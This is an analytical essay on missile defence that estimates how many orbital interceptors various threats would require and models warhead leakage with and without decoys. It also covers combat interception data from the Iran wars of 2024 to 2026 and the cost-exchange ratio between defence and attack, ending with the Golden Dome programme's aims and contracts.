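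Different assumptions explain most of this gap. The Society has interceptors fire at 45 seconds instead of 30, requires a hit by 165 seconds, and puts the satellites in orbits that reach 45 degrees latitude. Those changes raise the estimate from 350 to about 500. It also assumes the interceptor accelerates at 10 times the force of gravity, which takes about 40 seconds and shortens its reach by about 80 kilometres. That brings the total to about 725. The rest of the gap presumably arises because the Society's method guarantees at least one interceptor within reach at every moment, while the formula provides one on average, so there are sometimes two and sometimes none.

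For a defence against a single nuclear missile, guaranteed coverage is the right standard, because an attacker that can track satellites can choose its moment. The two methods probably differ less for a large salvo, such as one from Hami, because a circle that holds 110 interceptors on average will seldom be empty. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of around 7,800 interceptors for ten missiles, which Scientific American reported, is lower than the Society's. Lair and colleagues suspect that it is based on a release time of about 15 seconds.

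Release time is therefore one of the main points in dispute. Canavan argued in 2003 that better satellites would allow a release time of 30 seconds. Fifteen seconds would require a breakthrough in sensing and an almost fully automatic system, which might fire at a peaceful space launch. A mistake could be serious, because a defence against North Korea would send interceptors over China, and parts of them would come down in China or Russia.

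Two members of the American Physical Society's study group have since simulated interceptors that launch as soon as the system identifies a threat and correct their course as the missile's path becomes clear (Priedhorsky and Wells, 2026, *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*). Launching early would substantially reduce the number of interceptors required. Under the Society's assumptions, firing 15 seconds sooner at a Hwasong-18 would cut the constellation by about a quarter. The approach needs rocket motors that can vary their thrust over a wide range, and Priedhorsky and Wells left the problem of reliable early detection for later work.

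### What speed costs in weight

Faster interceptors would reduce the number needed, but they would carry more fuel and so weigh more. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) calculates the weight of such a weapon. The kill vehicle's sensors, computer and thrusters weigh about 30 kilograms. It also has to change its velocity by about 2.5 kilometres per second to follow a missile that is accelerating and may be dodging, and the fuel and tanks for this bring its weight to about 95 kilograms. The weapon also needs a booster to push the kill vehicle out of orbit and a "lifejacket", the part of the satellite that supplies power and shelter and stays behind when the interceptor leaves.

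The rocket equation gives the ratio of a rocket's fuelled mass to its empty mass as e^(ΔV/u), where ΔV is the change in speed and u is the exhaust speed. Each extra kilometre per second therefore multiplies the mass. Using Wright's method, Lair and colleagues estimate that the whole satellite would have a mass of 715 kilograms for an interceptor speed of 4 kilometres per second, 1,835 kilograms for 6 and 5,420 kilograms for 8. Against missiles launched from Hami, the fastest version needs about a quarter as many satellites as the slowest, but their total mass is nearly twice as great, at roughly 38,000 tonnes compared with 19,500.

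In 2025 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed Brilliant Swarms, a system of 1,000 to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each. Wright notes that the fuelled kill vehicle in his analysis is heavier than that on its own. He tested 2,000 satellites of 240 kilograms, spread evenly along their orbits, and allowed no time for the decision to fire. They covered 23 percent of the sky at 45 degrees latitude. Closing the gaps would take about 14,000 satellites, which over most of the area could still engage only one missile at a time. He concludes that partial cover amounts to no cover, since any state able to build an ICBM could track the satellites and launch through a gap. A state under attack has less freedom to choose when to launch, but this would not help the defender much, because the satellites in his example pass about a minute apart and many places lie between their tracks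 altogether.

Interceptors in low orbits would also need regular replacement, because thin air at these altitudes slows satellites down. Lair and colleagues expect them to last about five years, as Starlink satellites do, so roughly a fifth would need replacing every year, or about 5,500 in the Hami case. At 17.5 tonnes per Falcon 9 rocket, building that constellation would take some 1,100 launches, and maintaining it about 220 a year. Refuelling in orbit might extend the satellites' lives, but other parts would still fail.

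### Hits that come too late

An interceptor must hit a missile some seconds before its engines stop, because the warhead's range depends on its speed at that point and a missile gains speed fastest at the end. Wright calculates that if a hit stopped a solid-fuel missile with a range of 10,000 kilometres four seconds early, its warhead would still travel about 8,000 kilometres, enough to reach the north-western United States from North Korea. Stopping it five seconds early would reduce the range to 7,500 kilometres. To keep the warhead from reaching Alaska, the hit has to come about 12 seconds early.

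The 1,600 interceptors in the American Physical Society's estimate would not protect the whole country, because a hit at the 165-second deadline would come too late to protect Alaska or the northern parts of the Midwest and both coasts. Hits would have to come 10 seconds sooner to protect the northern cities and 20 seconds sooner to protect Alaska. By the geometry above, the 20-second change alone would raise the number of interceptors needed from 1,600 to about 2,500.

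Even a well-timed hit usually breaks the booster and leaves the warhead whole. The warhead then falls short of its target and may explode where it lands, which engineers call the shortfall problem. For a missile from North Korea, that could be in China, Russia, Canada or a part of the United States closer to the launch site. The warhead might also explode when the interceptor hits, which could blind the sensors tracking the other missiles. The American Physical Society notes that the warhead would probably come down where few people live, and that this would happen during a nuclear war. Neighbouring governments would still have reason to object to threats that might end with a warhead on their territory.

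When a missile carries several warheads, a small stage called a bus releases them one by one after the engines stop, so an interceptor that reaches the bus late misses most of them. Lair and colleagues estimated that 2,646 interceptors could cover 34 silos of Russia's new heavy missile, Sarmat, but they counted hits up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time the bus would have released most of its warheads. If only hits during the burn count, the formula gives about 5,500 interceptors.

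Hitting the missile is a further problem. The kill vehicle has to find the missile's body within a large and much brighter plume, while the missile accelerates and moves at about 6 kilometres per second. In 2025 the American Physical Society counted this among the problems that no one had yet shown how to solve. The constellation figures are minimums because they are calculated as if it had been solved.

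### Brilliant Pebbles

In 1961, the US Air Force started a programme called BAMBI to develop interceptors in orbit. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), begun in the 1980s to defend the country against Soviet missiles, produced a more detailed plan called Brilliant Pebbles. Each "pebble" was a small kill vehicle inside a housing called a lifejacket. It carried its own sensors, so it did not need other satellites to find its targets. The first phase of SDI's planned defence was to include 4,600 pebbles.

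In April 1990, Canavan and Teller argued in the journal *Nature* that such a defence would cost less than the missiles it destroyed, and proposed a trial with 100 pebbles. They sized the defence against the SS-18, the Soviet Union's heaviest missile, and allowed about 600 seconds for the intercept. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, answered in the same journal that the Soviet Union already had much faster-burning missiles. He estimated that the mobile SS-25 burned for 180 seconds and argued that a missile that burned for 100 seconds was feasible.

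The formula shows that the share of interceptors within reach depends heavily on how much time the defender has. This example assumes an SS-18 field with a radius of 52 kilometres, a latitude limit of 55.4 degrees, a release time of 30 seconds, and an interceptor speed of 6 kilometres per second, as in most studies of Brilliant Pebbles. If the defender has until 600 seconds after launch, about one interceptor in 11 is within reach. The share falls to one in 74 if the limit is 245 seconds, and to one in 600 if it is 100 seconds.

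Later evidence favoured Garwin on the missiles that already existed. Russia turned the SS-18 and SS-25 into satellite launchers and published data on them. The motors derived from the SS-25 burn for 186 seconds. Lair and colleagues calculated a burn time of 245 to 264 seconds from the data on the SS-18's first two stages. The 600 seconds also included the time the bus took to release its warheads, so a hit near the end of that period would have stopped very few of them.

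In *SDI*, written a month before the *Nature* article, Canavan (1990) estimated that about 20 percent of the interceptors would be within range if the Soviet Union launched everything at once. This share is far higher than the one in 248 at Hami because he assumed long engagements and a launch area that spanned a continent. *Space Based Interceptor Scaling*, a later undated note by Canavan, put the launch area at about 8,000 by 1,500 kilometres, so that interceptors over much of Eurasia could take part. Canavan (1990) also wrote that faster missiles in more compact fields could reduce the defence's effectiveness by a factor of ten, and proposed making the interceptors ten times cheaper to compensate.

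The pebbles' speed was another weak point. When Boeing began work on the problem in 1987, the technology of the time would have given an interceptor a speed of about 1 kilometre per second, according to Lair and colleagues. A 1992 test meant to try 2 kilometres per second failed. An interceptor with a third of the planned speed has about a third of the reach, so a defence against a small missile field would need about nine times as many interceptors.

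The Brilliant Pebbles programme ended in 1993. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004), a history by a Missile Defense Agency author, attributes this to opposition in Congress and the Clinton administration's lack of interest. It adds that the technology, much of it off the shelf, remained available. Some of it flew on Clementine, a probe that orbited the Moon. In 2007 the agency launched NFIRE, a satellite originally meant to fire a small projectile at a warhead. The agency removed the projectile before launch, after critics called it a step towards interceptors in space, and the satellite only observed missiles.

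### The advocates' case today

Supporters can point to two changes since 1993. The price of reaching low orbit has fallen by a factor of 20, according to the American Physical Society, and factories now produce satellites by the thousand. A constellation of 5,000 satellites seemed fanciful in 1990, and SpaceX now runs one twice that size, so the objection that nobody could build so many is much weaker. But an orbital interceptor, unlike an internet satellite, has to push a kill vehicle out of its orbit at 4 kilometres per second and hit an accelerating rocket, and the Pentagon has yet to buy a whole weapon system at commercial prices.

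Much of the remaining disagreement is about weight. In his note on scaling, Canavan assumed a kill vehicle of 4 kilograms without fuel, so that a complete interceptor with a speed of 6 kilometres per second would weigh about 30 kilograms. Wright assumes that the kill vehicle alone weighs 30 kilograms without fuel. He notes that four of the lightest thrusters on sale with enough power weigh about 13 kilograms. Wright's figure is more convincing for a system due within a few years because it rests on existing hardware. But if engineers closed even part of the gap, higher speeds would become practical, and at 8 kilometres per second the Hami constellation would be smaller than Starlink.

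Advocates also defend a more modest aim. Canavan estimated that 100 to 150 interceptors could cover a single slow missile with a burn time of 250 seconds, then a reasonable guess for a small nuclear power. In a 2004 talk he argued that a defence concentrated on a small country such as North Korea could be much cheaper than people believed. Critics replied in *Not So Fast* (2005). North Korea has since tested the Hwasong-18, whose shorter burn weakens his case. By his equations for range, with a delay of 45 seconds, shortening the burn from 250 to 170 seconds cuts the reach of his slowest-accelerating interceptor by more than half and requires about six times as many interceptors.

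The best argument for a defence in orbit is still protection against limited attacks. In 1990 Canavan pointed out that the threat of retaliation cannot deter an accident, a rogue commander or an irrational leader. He also argued that a defence would remove an enemy's smaller options. At the time, a dozen warheads might have been enough to cut the United States off from Europe. A defence might have raised that number to hundreds, and an attack on that scale would have been far riskier. A defended state could therefore dismiss some threats that it must now take seriously, such as a single warning shot. But a rival that could still launch a hundred missiles at once would keep its main deterrent.

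CSIS (2022) noted that even well-known critics of current missile defence programmes had backed some form of boost-phase defence. Garwin, for example, proposed drones armed with fast interceptors off the North Korean coast, decades after the dispute over Brilliant Pebbles. Such drones could operate without threatening Russian or Chinese missiles. They might intercept North Korea's older liquid-fuel missiles, but the American Physical Society found that they would be too slow to intercept a Hwasong-18 launched from many parts of the country.

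Others would use interceptors in orbit to hit missiles in midcourse instead. Mike Griffin, a former head of technology at the Pentagon, regards midcourse as the "low-hanging fruit", according to Sherman (2025), in *Griffin*. In a CSIS model, an interceptor has about 12 minutes to reach a missile flying from North Korea to Guam, so each satellite covers a far larger area than it would against rising missiles. But the missile has by then released its decoys. Wright adds that an early midcourse hit would leave sensors even less time to tell decoys from warheads than they have with ground-based interceptors.

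### Lasers

A laser beam arrives almost at once, so its range is limited by power and focus rather than travel time. A beam of wavelength λ from a mirror of diameter D spreads at a distance d to a spot roughly λ × d / D across, or wider. A chemical laser with a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres and a 3-metre mirror would light up a spot about a metre wide at 1,000 kilometres, and would have to hold it on a moving missile until the casing failed. Missile builders can lengthen that time by using a tougher casing.

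Lasers also scale differently from interceptors, because each interceptor can be used only once, whereas a laser can turn to the next missile while it has fuel and time. According to a letter in Physics Today in July 1986, Garwin had accepted that the number of extra lasers needed grew only with the square root of the number of missiles added, so four times as many extra missiles would require only twice as many extra lasers. He had also, according to the letter, cut his estimate of the laser satellites needed to stop 1,400 Soviet ICBMs from 2,400 to 79. The size of that change shows how uncertain estimates were for a weapon that did not exist. A year later, Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel debated whether chemical lasers on the ground, with mirrors in orbit to redirect their beams, would need 20 megawatts to destroy a rising missile.

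In 1990 Canavan thought that lasers might in time become the main weapon for the boost phase, and that particle beams could help tell heavy warheads from light decoys. Progress has been slow. The American Physical Society estimates that a well-focused 3-megawatt laser on an aircraft could disable a solid-fuel missile up to about 300 kilometres away by holding its beam on the target for 5 to 20 seconds. The US Navy's 60-kilowatt HELIOS laser has one-fiftieth of that power and can destroy only soft targets at short range. The Society reports wide agreement that lasers on aircraft, drones or satellites will not be technically capable of stopping an ICBM in its boost phase before about 2040.

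## How many warheads get through

Even a good interceptor sometimes misses, so a defender fires several at each warhead. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, worked out how many warheads should then get through. He directed a science programme at Stanford University and wrote while Washington was deciding whether to build a national defence. His model treats each shot as the toss of a weighted coin:

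1. Let p be the kill probability, the chance that one interceptor destroys its target. The chance that it misses is 1 − p.
2. If the defender fires k interceptors at a warhead, and each hits or misses independently of the others, the warhead gets through only when all of them miss. The probability of that is (1 − p)^k.
3. If n warheads attack, n × (1 − p)^k of them get through on average. The chance that none does is (1 − (1 − p)^k)^n.

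The ground-based system's test record gives a rough starting value of 0.55 for p. With four interceptors per warhead, leakage is 0.45^4, or 4.1 percent. Against 100 warheads, 400 interceptors would let about four through on average, with a 1.5 percent chance that none got through.

One or two Russian submarines could launch 100 warheads. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates that one submarine carries 64, while an article on the defence site War on the Rocks puts the number at about 100. The US now has 44 interceptors in silos, enough to fire four at each of 11 warheads. Without decoys, the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent.

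To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 100 warheads, the defender needs nine interceptors per warhead, or 900 in all. Against 1,500 warheads, roughly what Russia has on its ballistic missiles today, it needs twelve per warhead, or 18,000 in all. The table gives the interceptors needed per warhead for the same 90 percent chance at other kill probabilities.

| Kill probability | 10 warheads | 100 warheads | 1,500 warheads |
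|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| 0.55 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Each extra interceptor fired at a warhead multiplies its chance of getting through by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one interceptor destroys it. The number of interceptors needed per warhead therefore grows slowly as the attack grows. Raising p from 0.55 to 0.80 roughly halves the interceptors needed.

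Nine or twelve shots per warhead may not be practical. Wilkening considers four a reasonable upper limit, because the defender has to track every interceptor in flight and the sensor on a later one may mistake an earlier one for the target. Commanders will also want to hold some interceptors back in case another attack follows. With only four shots per warhead, p, the chance that a single shot destroys its warhead, would have to be about 0.82 to give a 90 percent chance of stopping an entire attack of 100 warheads, and about 0.91 for an attack of 1,500. In 1999 designers hoped for 0.80 to 0.85 against single warheads without countermeasures.

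In the 1990s the Pentagon wanted 95 percent confidence of destroying at least 95 percent of an attack of up to 20 warheads. This requirement allowed one warhead in 20 to get through, and Wilkening calculated that a defence that just met it against 20 warheads would have only a 67 percent chance of stopping them all.

Supporters of missile defence object to judging it by whether any warheads get through. The military blog Naval Gazing argues that a defence that stops half the missiles halves the deaths. An attacker could aim two warheads at each target to make up for the losses, but could then attack only half as many targets. This argument is sound for limiting damage, but coercion requires a more effective defence. The blog estimates that even a defence that stopped 99 percent of warheads would let 10 to 15 Russian ones through, and its author doubts that any US president would risk such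 losses without extreme need.

### Decoys and misjudged warheads

Decoys use up interceptors when the defender's sensors mistake them for warheads. They also protect the warheads that the sensors mistake for decoys, because the defender doesn't fire at those. Let a be the share of warheads that the sensors classify correctly, and b the share of decoys that they mistake for warheads. With W warheads and D decoys in the attack, the defender has to shoot at a × W + b × D objects.

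The defender measures something about each object, such as its brightness, and classifies the object as a warhead if the measurement is above a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the defender correctly identifies more real warheads but also mistakes more decoys for warheads. Wilkening expected that a defender with little information about an opponent's warheads would have to set the threshold quite low.

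Suppose each of 100 warheads travels with nine decoys, and p is still 0.55. If the sensors cannot tell them apart, the defender must fire nine interceptors at each of 1,000 objects, which takes 9,000 interceptors instead of 900. Now suppose better sensors reject 90 percent of the decoys but also mistake 2 percent of the warheads for decoys. The defender then has 188 objects to hit and needs only about 1,700 interceptors, but two warheads on average arrive unopposed. The chance of stopping every warhead is about 12 percent, and more interceptors cannot raise it above about 13 percent. To keep that chance at 90 percent, the sensors could mistake at most about one warhead in a thousand for a decoy.

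Wilkening's companion paper, *How Much Ballistic Missile Defense Is Enough?*, estimated that 100 interceptors at one or two sites should be able to stop 10 to 20 apparent warheads. Apparent warheads include decoys that the sensors mistake for warheads, so two missiles, each carrying one warhead and nine convincing balloon decoys, would reach the top of that range.

Firing in two rounds would save interceptors, which is why the National Academies recommended it in 2012. Against 100 warheads without decoys, the defender could fire two interceptors at each, see which warheads survived, and fire seven more at each of those. This would use about 340 interceptors on average, instead of 900 fired all at once, with the same leakage. But the second round takes time, so each site can protect a smaller area. Wilkening estimated that the continental United States would need four to nine sites. An attacker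 could send every warhead into the area of one site, so each site would need its own 340 interceptors, or roughly 1,400 to 3,100 in total. The defender must also be able to tell which warheads survived the first round, because it would not fire again at one that looked destroyed.

### When all the shots fail together

The formula's weakest assumption is that shots miss independently of one another. Interceptors of the same type have the same sensor and software, receive the same radar data and compare their sensor readings with the same stored description of a warhead. If that description is wrong, later shots will miss for the same reason as the first.

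Wilkening accounts for common-mode failures, which defeat every interceptor fired at a warhead, by writing the chance of destroying the warhead as K = T × (1 − (1 − p)^k). T is the probability that the defence detects, tracks and correctly classifies the warhead and passes the data to its interceptors, p is the chance that a single interceptor then destroys it, and k is the number of interceptors fired at it. Adding interceptors brings the part in brackets closer to 1 but leaves T unchanged. For an 80 percent chance of stopping all of ten warheads, T has to be at least 0.978. If T is lower, no number of interceptors is enough.

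The chance of a perfect defence depends on whether faults affect warheads separately or all at once. If the defence has an independent 5 percent chance of losing track of each of 100 warheads, about five get through on average, and the chance of stopping all of them is below 1 percent. If there is instead a 5 percent chance of a single fault that disables the whole defence, such as a software error or a nuclear explosion that blinds the main radars, the average is still five, but either all 100 warheads get through or none do. In that case, buying more interceptors can't raise the chance of a perfect defence above 95 percent.

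A shared weakness can do great harm even if it is only partial. Suppose the kill probability is 0.9 if the enemy's decoys are of a kind the designers expected and 0.2 if they are not, and that the two cases are equally likely. The average is still 0.55. With four interceptors per warhead, almost no warheads would get through in the good case and about 41 in 100 would in the bad one. That is an average of about 20, compared with four in the simple formula. Nine interceptors per warhead would give about a 50 percent chance of stopping everything, compared with 93 percent in the formula. This is a concern for the ground-based system because no public test has shown how it performs against realistic decoys.

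Testing finds such faults slowly. A fault that appears in one engagement out of 20 has a 36 percent chance of staying hidden through 20 realistic tests, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once would require 59 tests. The ground-based system has had only 20 tests of any kind. A weakness that depends on an enemy's secret countermeasure might never appear in testing.

The Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, ran into an unforeseen problem in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's missiles were so badly built that they swerved and broke apart on the way down, and the debris acted as unplanned decoys. Early claims put Patriot's success rate at 96 percent. The Army later lowered its claim to 40 percent for missiles aimed at Israel and 70 percent for those fired at Saudi Arabia. Government auditors concluded that the evidence supported only 9 percent. Today's Patriots are much better, but the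 episode shows that one unforeseen problem can make a whole defence fall far short, and that it can take a long time to find out.

### What layers add

Separate layers of defence are the best protection against common-mode failure. If a warhead has to survive two independent layers, its chance of getting through is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Wilkening gives the example of two layers that each stop 97 percent of warheads. Together they stop about 99.9 percent, which gives a 90 percent chance of destroying every warhead in an attack of 100.

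Layering works only if the layers have separate sensors and fail for separate reasons. If each warhead had a 1 percent chance of a fault that defeats both layers, the chance of stopping all 100 warheads would fall from about 90 percent to 33 percent. Wilkening found that the results in his example of a two-layer regional defence hold only if shared errors stay below about 0.1 percent, and he saw few ways to test for such errors under realistic wartime conditions.

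Orbital and ground-based interceptors would fail fairly independently in one important respect, because balloon decoys cannot protect a missile whose engines are still burning. By the simple formula, an orbital layer that stopped half of all missiles would reduce leakage slightly less than one more ground-based interceptor per warhead, multiplying it by 0.5 instead of 0.45. Its real value would be greater, because it would also halve the number of decoys and would still stop some missiles if the ground-based interceptors could not recognise their targets.

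The layers of one national system would still share early-warning satellites and a command network. A nuclear explosion in space could hamper midcourse and terminal radars at once. The network planned for Golden Dome should make each layer more accurate, but a failure in it would affect them all. An attacker can also try to produce shared failures, for example by launching all its missiles at the same moment, so that the orbital layer runs out of interceptors within reach and the later layers face many warheads at once.

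### Combat since 2024

Recent wars have produced hundreds of interceptions outside scripted tests. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, again in June 2025, and at Israel and the Gulf states in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Most figures come from governments that were fighting, and the reported success rates do not all measure the same thing.

Some missiles fail without being intercepted. US officials said about half of Iran's missiles malfunctioned in its April 2024 attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* examined the October attack. Iran launched about 200 missiles and Israel detected about 180, while videos of some 45 of the launches show four failures. Both methods suggest a failure rate of about 10 percent. The rate was probably lower than in April because Iran had switched to newer solid-fuel missiles.

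In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 missiles in 12 days, and between 59 and 64 struck Israeli soil, according to the BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War*. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA, 2025), a think tank sympathetic to Israel, counted 574 missiles and estimated that the defenders tried to intercept only about 258. The rest presumably malfunctioned or were heading for empty ground. The common reading that the defence was nearly 90 percent effective counts these missiles as successes. JINSA also counted 57 hits on populated areas. If the defenders tried and failed to stop all 57, they stopped 201 of the 258, or 78 percent. The rate was higher if some of the 57 got through without anyone firing at them.

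The defence used up interceptors quickly. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* estimates that the United States fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 of the navy's SM-3s in those 12 days. Israel also fired its own interceptors.

In the larger 2026 war, US and regional forces intercepted more than 1,500 ballistic missiles in 38 days, the US commander in the region told Congress (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran*, 2026). The Israeli military counted about 650 missiles fired at Israel by the ceasefire on 8 April. The New Arab (2026) reported that half of them carried cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Interceptors have to hit these missiles before they open. In 1999 Wilkening ranked missiles filled with many small chemical or biological bomblets among the hardest threats to regional defences.

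Reported success rates were high. The United Arab Emirates, which said that Iran had fired 378 ballistic missiles at it, claimed to have intercepted 99 percent of missiles by 10 March (Armstrong, 2026). Other Gulf states reported 80 to 90 percent, which CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* qualified with "if true". JINSA's *More Than 90% of Iranian Missiles Intercepted* gave an overall rate above 90 percent, but this included drones. The defenders may have overstated their success, as they did in 1991, but an overstatement as large as that one seems unlikely, since Iran launched hundreds of missiles and hit relatively little.

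US forces had fired about 1,700 Patriot, 200 THAAD and 150 Standard interceptors by August, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. That is about 1.4 interceptors for each of 1,500 intercepted missiles, but the true ratio is higher because this count leaves out interceptors fired by Israel and the Gulf states. Ynet's *US shoulders much of Israel’s missile defense in Iran war* reports Pentagon assessments that, in defending Israel alone, the United States fired more than 200 THAAD and 100 Standard interceptors, while Israel fired fewer than 100 Arrow and about 90 David's Sling interceptors.

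By late July the United States had 234 to 278 of its 452 THAAD interceptors left, and 759 to 827 Patriots, about a third of its pre-war Patriot stock, according to CSIS estimates in Stars and Stripes (2026), the US military newspaper. Some Gulf states were worse off. JINSA's report estimated that Bahrain might have fired up to 87 percent of its Patriots within the first weeks. The Congressional Budget Office expects that replacing some types of US interceptor will take at least five years. Lockheed Martin and its suppliers plan to raise yearly capacity from 96 to 400 THAAD interceptors and from about 600 to 2,000 of the newest Patriots, but Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* noted in November that no THAAD deliveries were due in 2026.

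A shortage of interceptors raises leakage even when each one works as well as before. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, warned that low stocks might force commanders to take more risks. Ukraine has already reached that point. According to Fakti.bg's *The Daily Telegraph*, a Bulgarian summary of Western press reports, a Ukrainian official said the country had ten Patriot missiles left on 7 October 2026. The summary also reports that Ukraine had been receiving about 12 a month when President Zelensky put the need at around 150. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *ПВО на Украине работает по особому принципу* reports that Ukrainian crews now fire one interceptor at each ballistic missile instead of the usual two, and bring down five in 40. This is a Russian tabloid retelling a New York Times report, so its account should be treated with caution, especially the five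 in 40 figure. Higher leakage is consistent with the formula, which gives 20 percent leakage with two shots at a kill probability of 0.55 and 45 percent with one.

### From regional missiles to ICBMs

These results make nuclear defence look easier than it is. ICBM warheads arrive much faster than the missiles Iran fires, and they may travel with decoys. Iran's launches also fell sharply after the first four days of the 2026 war, while US and Israeli aircraft were attacking its launchers, so the defenders never faced its whole arsenal at once. War on the Rocks noted that some medium-range missiles got through even though the defenders fired several interceptors at each one.

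Each missile that gets through also does far more harm if it carries a nuclear warhead. Armstrong counted 20 people killed by Iranian missiles in Israel, or about four deaths for every hundred missiles. One nuclear explosion over a large city could kill a million. If the Emirates' 99 percent interception rate were accurate and every missile had carried a nuclear warhead, about four warheads would have got through.

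In other respects the same wars may understate what a national defence could do. Israel and the Gulf states fought for weeks and had to consider how many interceptors they would need the following month, while a defender facing a nuclear attack would have every reason to fire all its interceptors. Iran could see which attacks succeeded and change its tactics, as it did when it moved from large barrages to small, frequent ones. Nuclear powers have never fired a mass salvo, and some of their missiles would fail too. An ICBM's long flight also gives a defender time to observe it and perhaps to shoot twice, whereas a regional missile arrives within minutes.

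Advocates are right that combat has settled an old doubt by showing that interceptors can repeatedly destroy missiles by direct collision, even when ordinary crews operate them without knowing when the next missile is coming. But those crews mostly faced single warheads or cluster bombs, so their success is little evidence that a defence could find a nuclear warhead inside a balloon. The wars have also used up some of the interceptors that planners hoped to adapt for defending the United States. At four shots per object, the roughly 250 THAAD interceptors that remained in July could engage about 60 objects, even if the army moved them all home and upgraded them to stop ICBMs.

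## What defence costs compared with attack

A defender that fires four interceptors at each warhead must buy 400 more when a rival adds 100 warheads. Whether it can keep doing so depends on what each side pays. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount the defender must spend to offset each extra dollar the attacker spends. At a ratio of 3, a rival that spends $1 billion on new missiles forces the defender to spend $3 billion to stay as safe as before. At a ratio below 1, the rival would exhaust its budget first.

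If a state wants to use missile defence to coerce a rival, the rival will try to restore its ability to retaliate. The cost of defence relative to attack determines how much the state must spend to prevent that.

### Nitze's three tests

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, gave the idea its best-known form while the Strategic Defense Initiative was still a research programme. He spoke to the World Affairs Council in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and elaborated on his tests in a speech the next year. A defence had to pass three:

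1. It must work.
2. It must survive an attack on itself. Otherwise, Time reported him as saying, the defences would be "tempting targets".
3. It must be "cost-effective at the margin". Adding to the defence must cost less than the extra missiles and countermeasures that would overcome it.

"At the margin" means that the test applies to the next purchase rather than to total spending. A $1 trillion shield could pass if each further improvement cost less than the missiles it cancelled, and a cheap shield could fail if its improvements cost more. Nitze was concerned about an arms race. He argued that if adding missiles was cheaper than adding defences, a defence would encourage the other side to build more missiles.

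Nitze did not think US technology could pass the third test at the time. In his memoir he defended the test by saying that a breakthrough was possible and that the prospect of one gave Washington leverage in arms talks. Some supporters of missile defence suspected that he wanted to trade the programme for Soviet concessions.

The cost comparison also applies to attacks on the interceptors themselves. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, the US weapons laboratory, estimated a cost ratio of about 40 to 1 in favour of small ground-launched missiles shooting down undefended Brilliant Pebbles interceptors. Lair and colleagues, who cite the study, add that the anti-satellite missiles Russia and China have since tested probably cost much more than it assumed.

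### Why warheads and decoys favoured the attacker

In the 1960s, General Glenn Kent of the US Air Force and other analysts compared the cost of defending American cities with the cost of attacking them. They found that the United States would always have to spend more to bring the expected damage back down to a given level than the Soviet Union had spent on the extra missiles that raised it. Missiles with several warheads then made the defender's position much worse, and the result helped persuade both governments to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

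Suppose an attacker adds a missile that costs A and releases m warheads and d convincing decoys, and the defender tries to intercept the warheads in midcourse. If the defender fires k interceptors at every object, and each interceptor costs I, the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's is R = I × k × (m + d) / A.

Russia and China do not publish the price of their missiles, so for A the table uses a guess of $500 million for an ICBM with its warheads, silo and upkeep. This is probably high, which favours the defender, because the Pentagon's Next Generation Interceptor is also a large rocket in a silo, and the Pentagon expected 31 of them to cost $18 billion over their lifetime, or about $580 million each, including development. For I, the table uses the $30 million that the Missile Defense Agency will pay for an SM-3 Block IIA, the cheapest interceptor to have hit a target of ICBM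 range.

| What the new missile releases | Interceptors needed, at four per object | Defender's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 warhead | 4 | $120 million | 0.24 |
| 3 warheads | 12 | $360 million | 0.72 |
| 10 warheads, or 1 warhead and 9 decoys | 40 | $1.2 billion | 2.4 |
| 10 warheads and 90 decoys | 400 | $12 billion | 24 |

On these numbers, a missile with one warhead and no decoys is a poor investment for the attacker. But the numbers hold only if every interceptor can reach every warhead. If the defence had four separate sites that couldn't cover for one another, it would have to add the full number of interceptors at each site, and every ratio in the table would quadruple.

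An attacker may not need new missiles. Russia could load 100 stored warheads onto its existing missiles for little more than the cost of the work, but the defender would then need 400 more interceptors, which would cost $12 billion at one site.

A hit during the boost phase stops everything a missile carries, so the absentee ratio replaces m and d in the formula. The present US programme will soon show what orbital interceptors cost.

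### Golden Dome's aims, budget and contracts

President Trump ordered the programme on 27 January 2025, under the name Iron Dome for America. The order covered missile attacks of every kind "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". In May he said the system would cost $175 billion, take three years and have a success rate "very close to 100 percent".

The Pentagon's plan is narrower and slower. General Guetlein described it in a September 2026 speech, covered by the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would connect and improve weapons the Pentagon mostly already has. It would defend against an attack by a small nuclear state and against "decapitation", a surprise attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. A second stage, due by 2035, would add lasers or similar weapons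 and new sensors. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years.

Neither of the first stage's aims would give the United States much new power over Russia or China. Protecting leaders from a surprise attack makes US retaliation more certain but doesn't affect Russia's or China's ability to retaliate.

MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* reports that Guetlein said in September that the first operational site was in place and the command network had passed two tests. The orbital interceptors are at an earlier stage. In April 2026 the Space Force awarded contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies, which compete for prizes at four milestones. The first involved moving data from sensors to interceptors and running engines on the ground. The next, starting in 2027, requires companies to launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds receives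 $126 million, and the fastest receives another $40 million.

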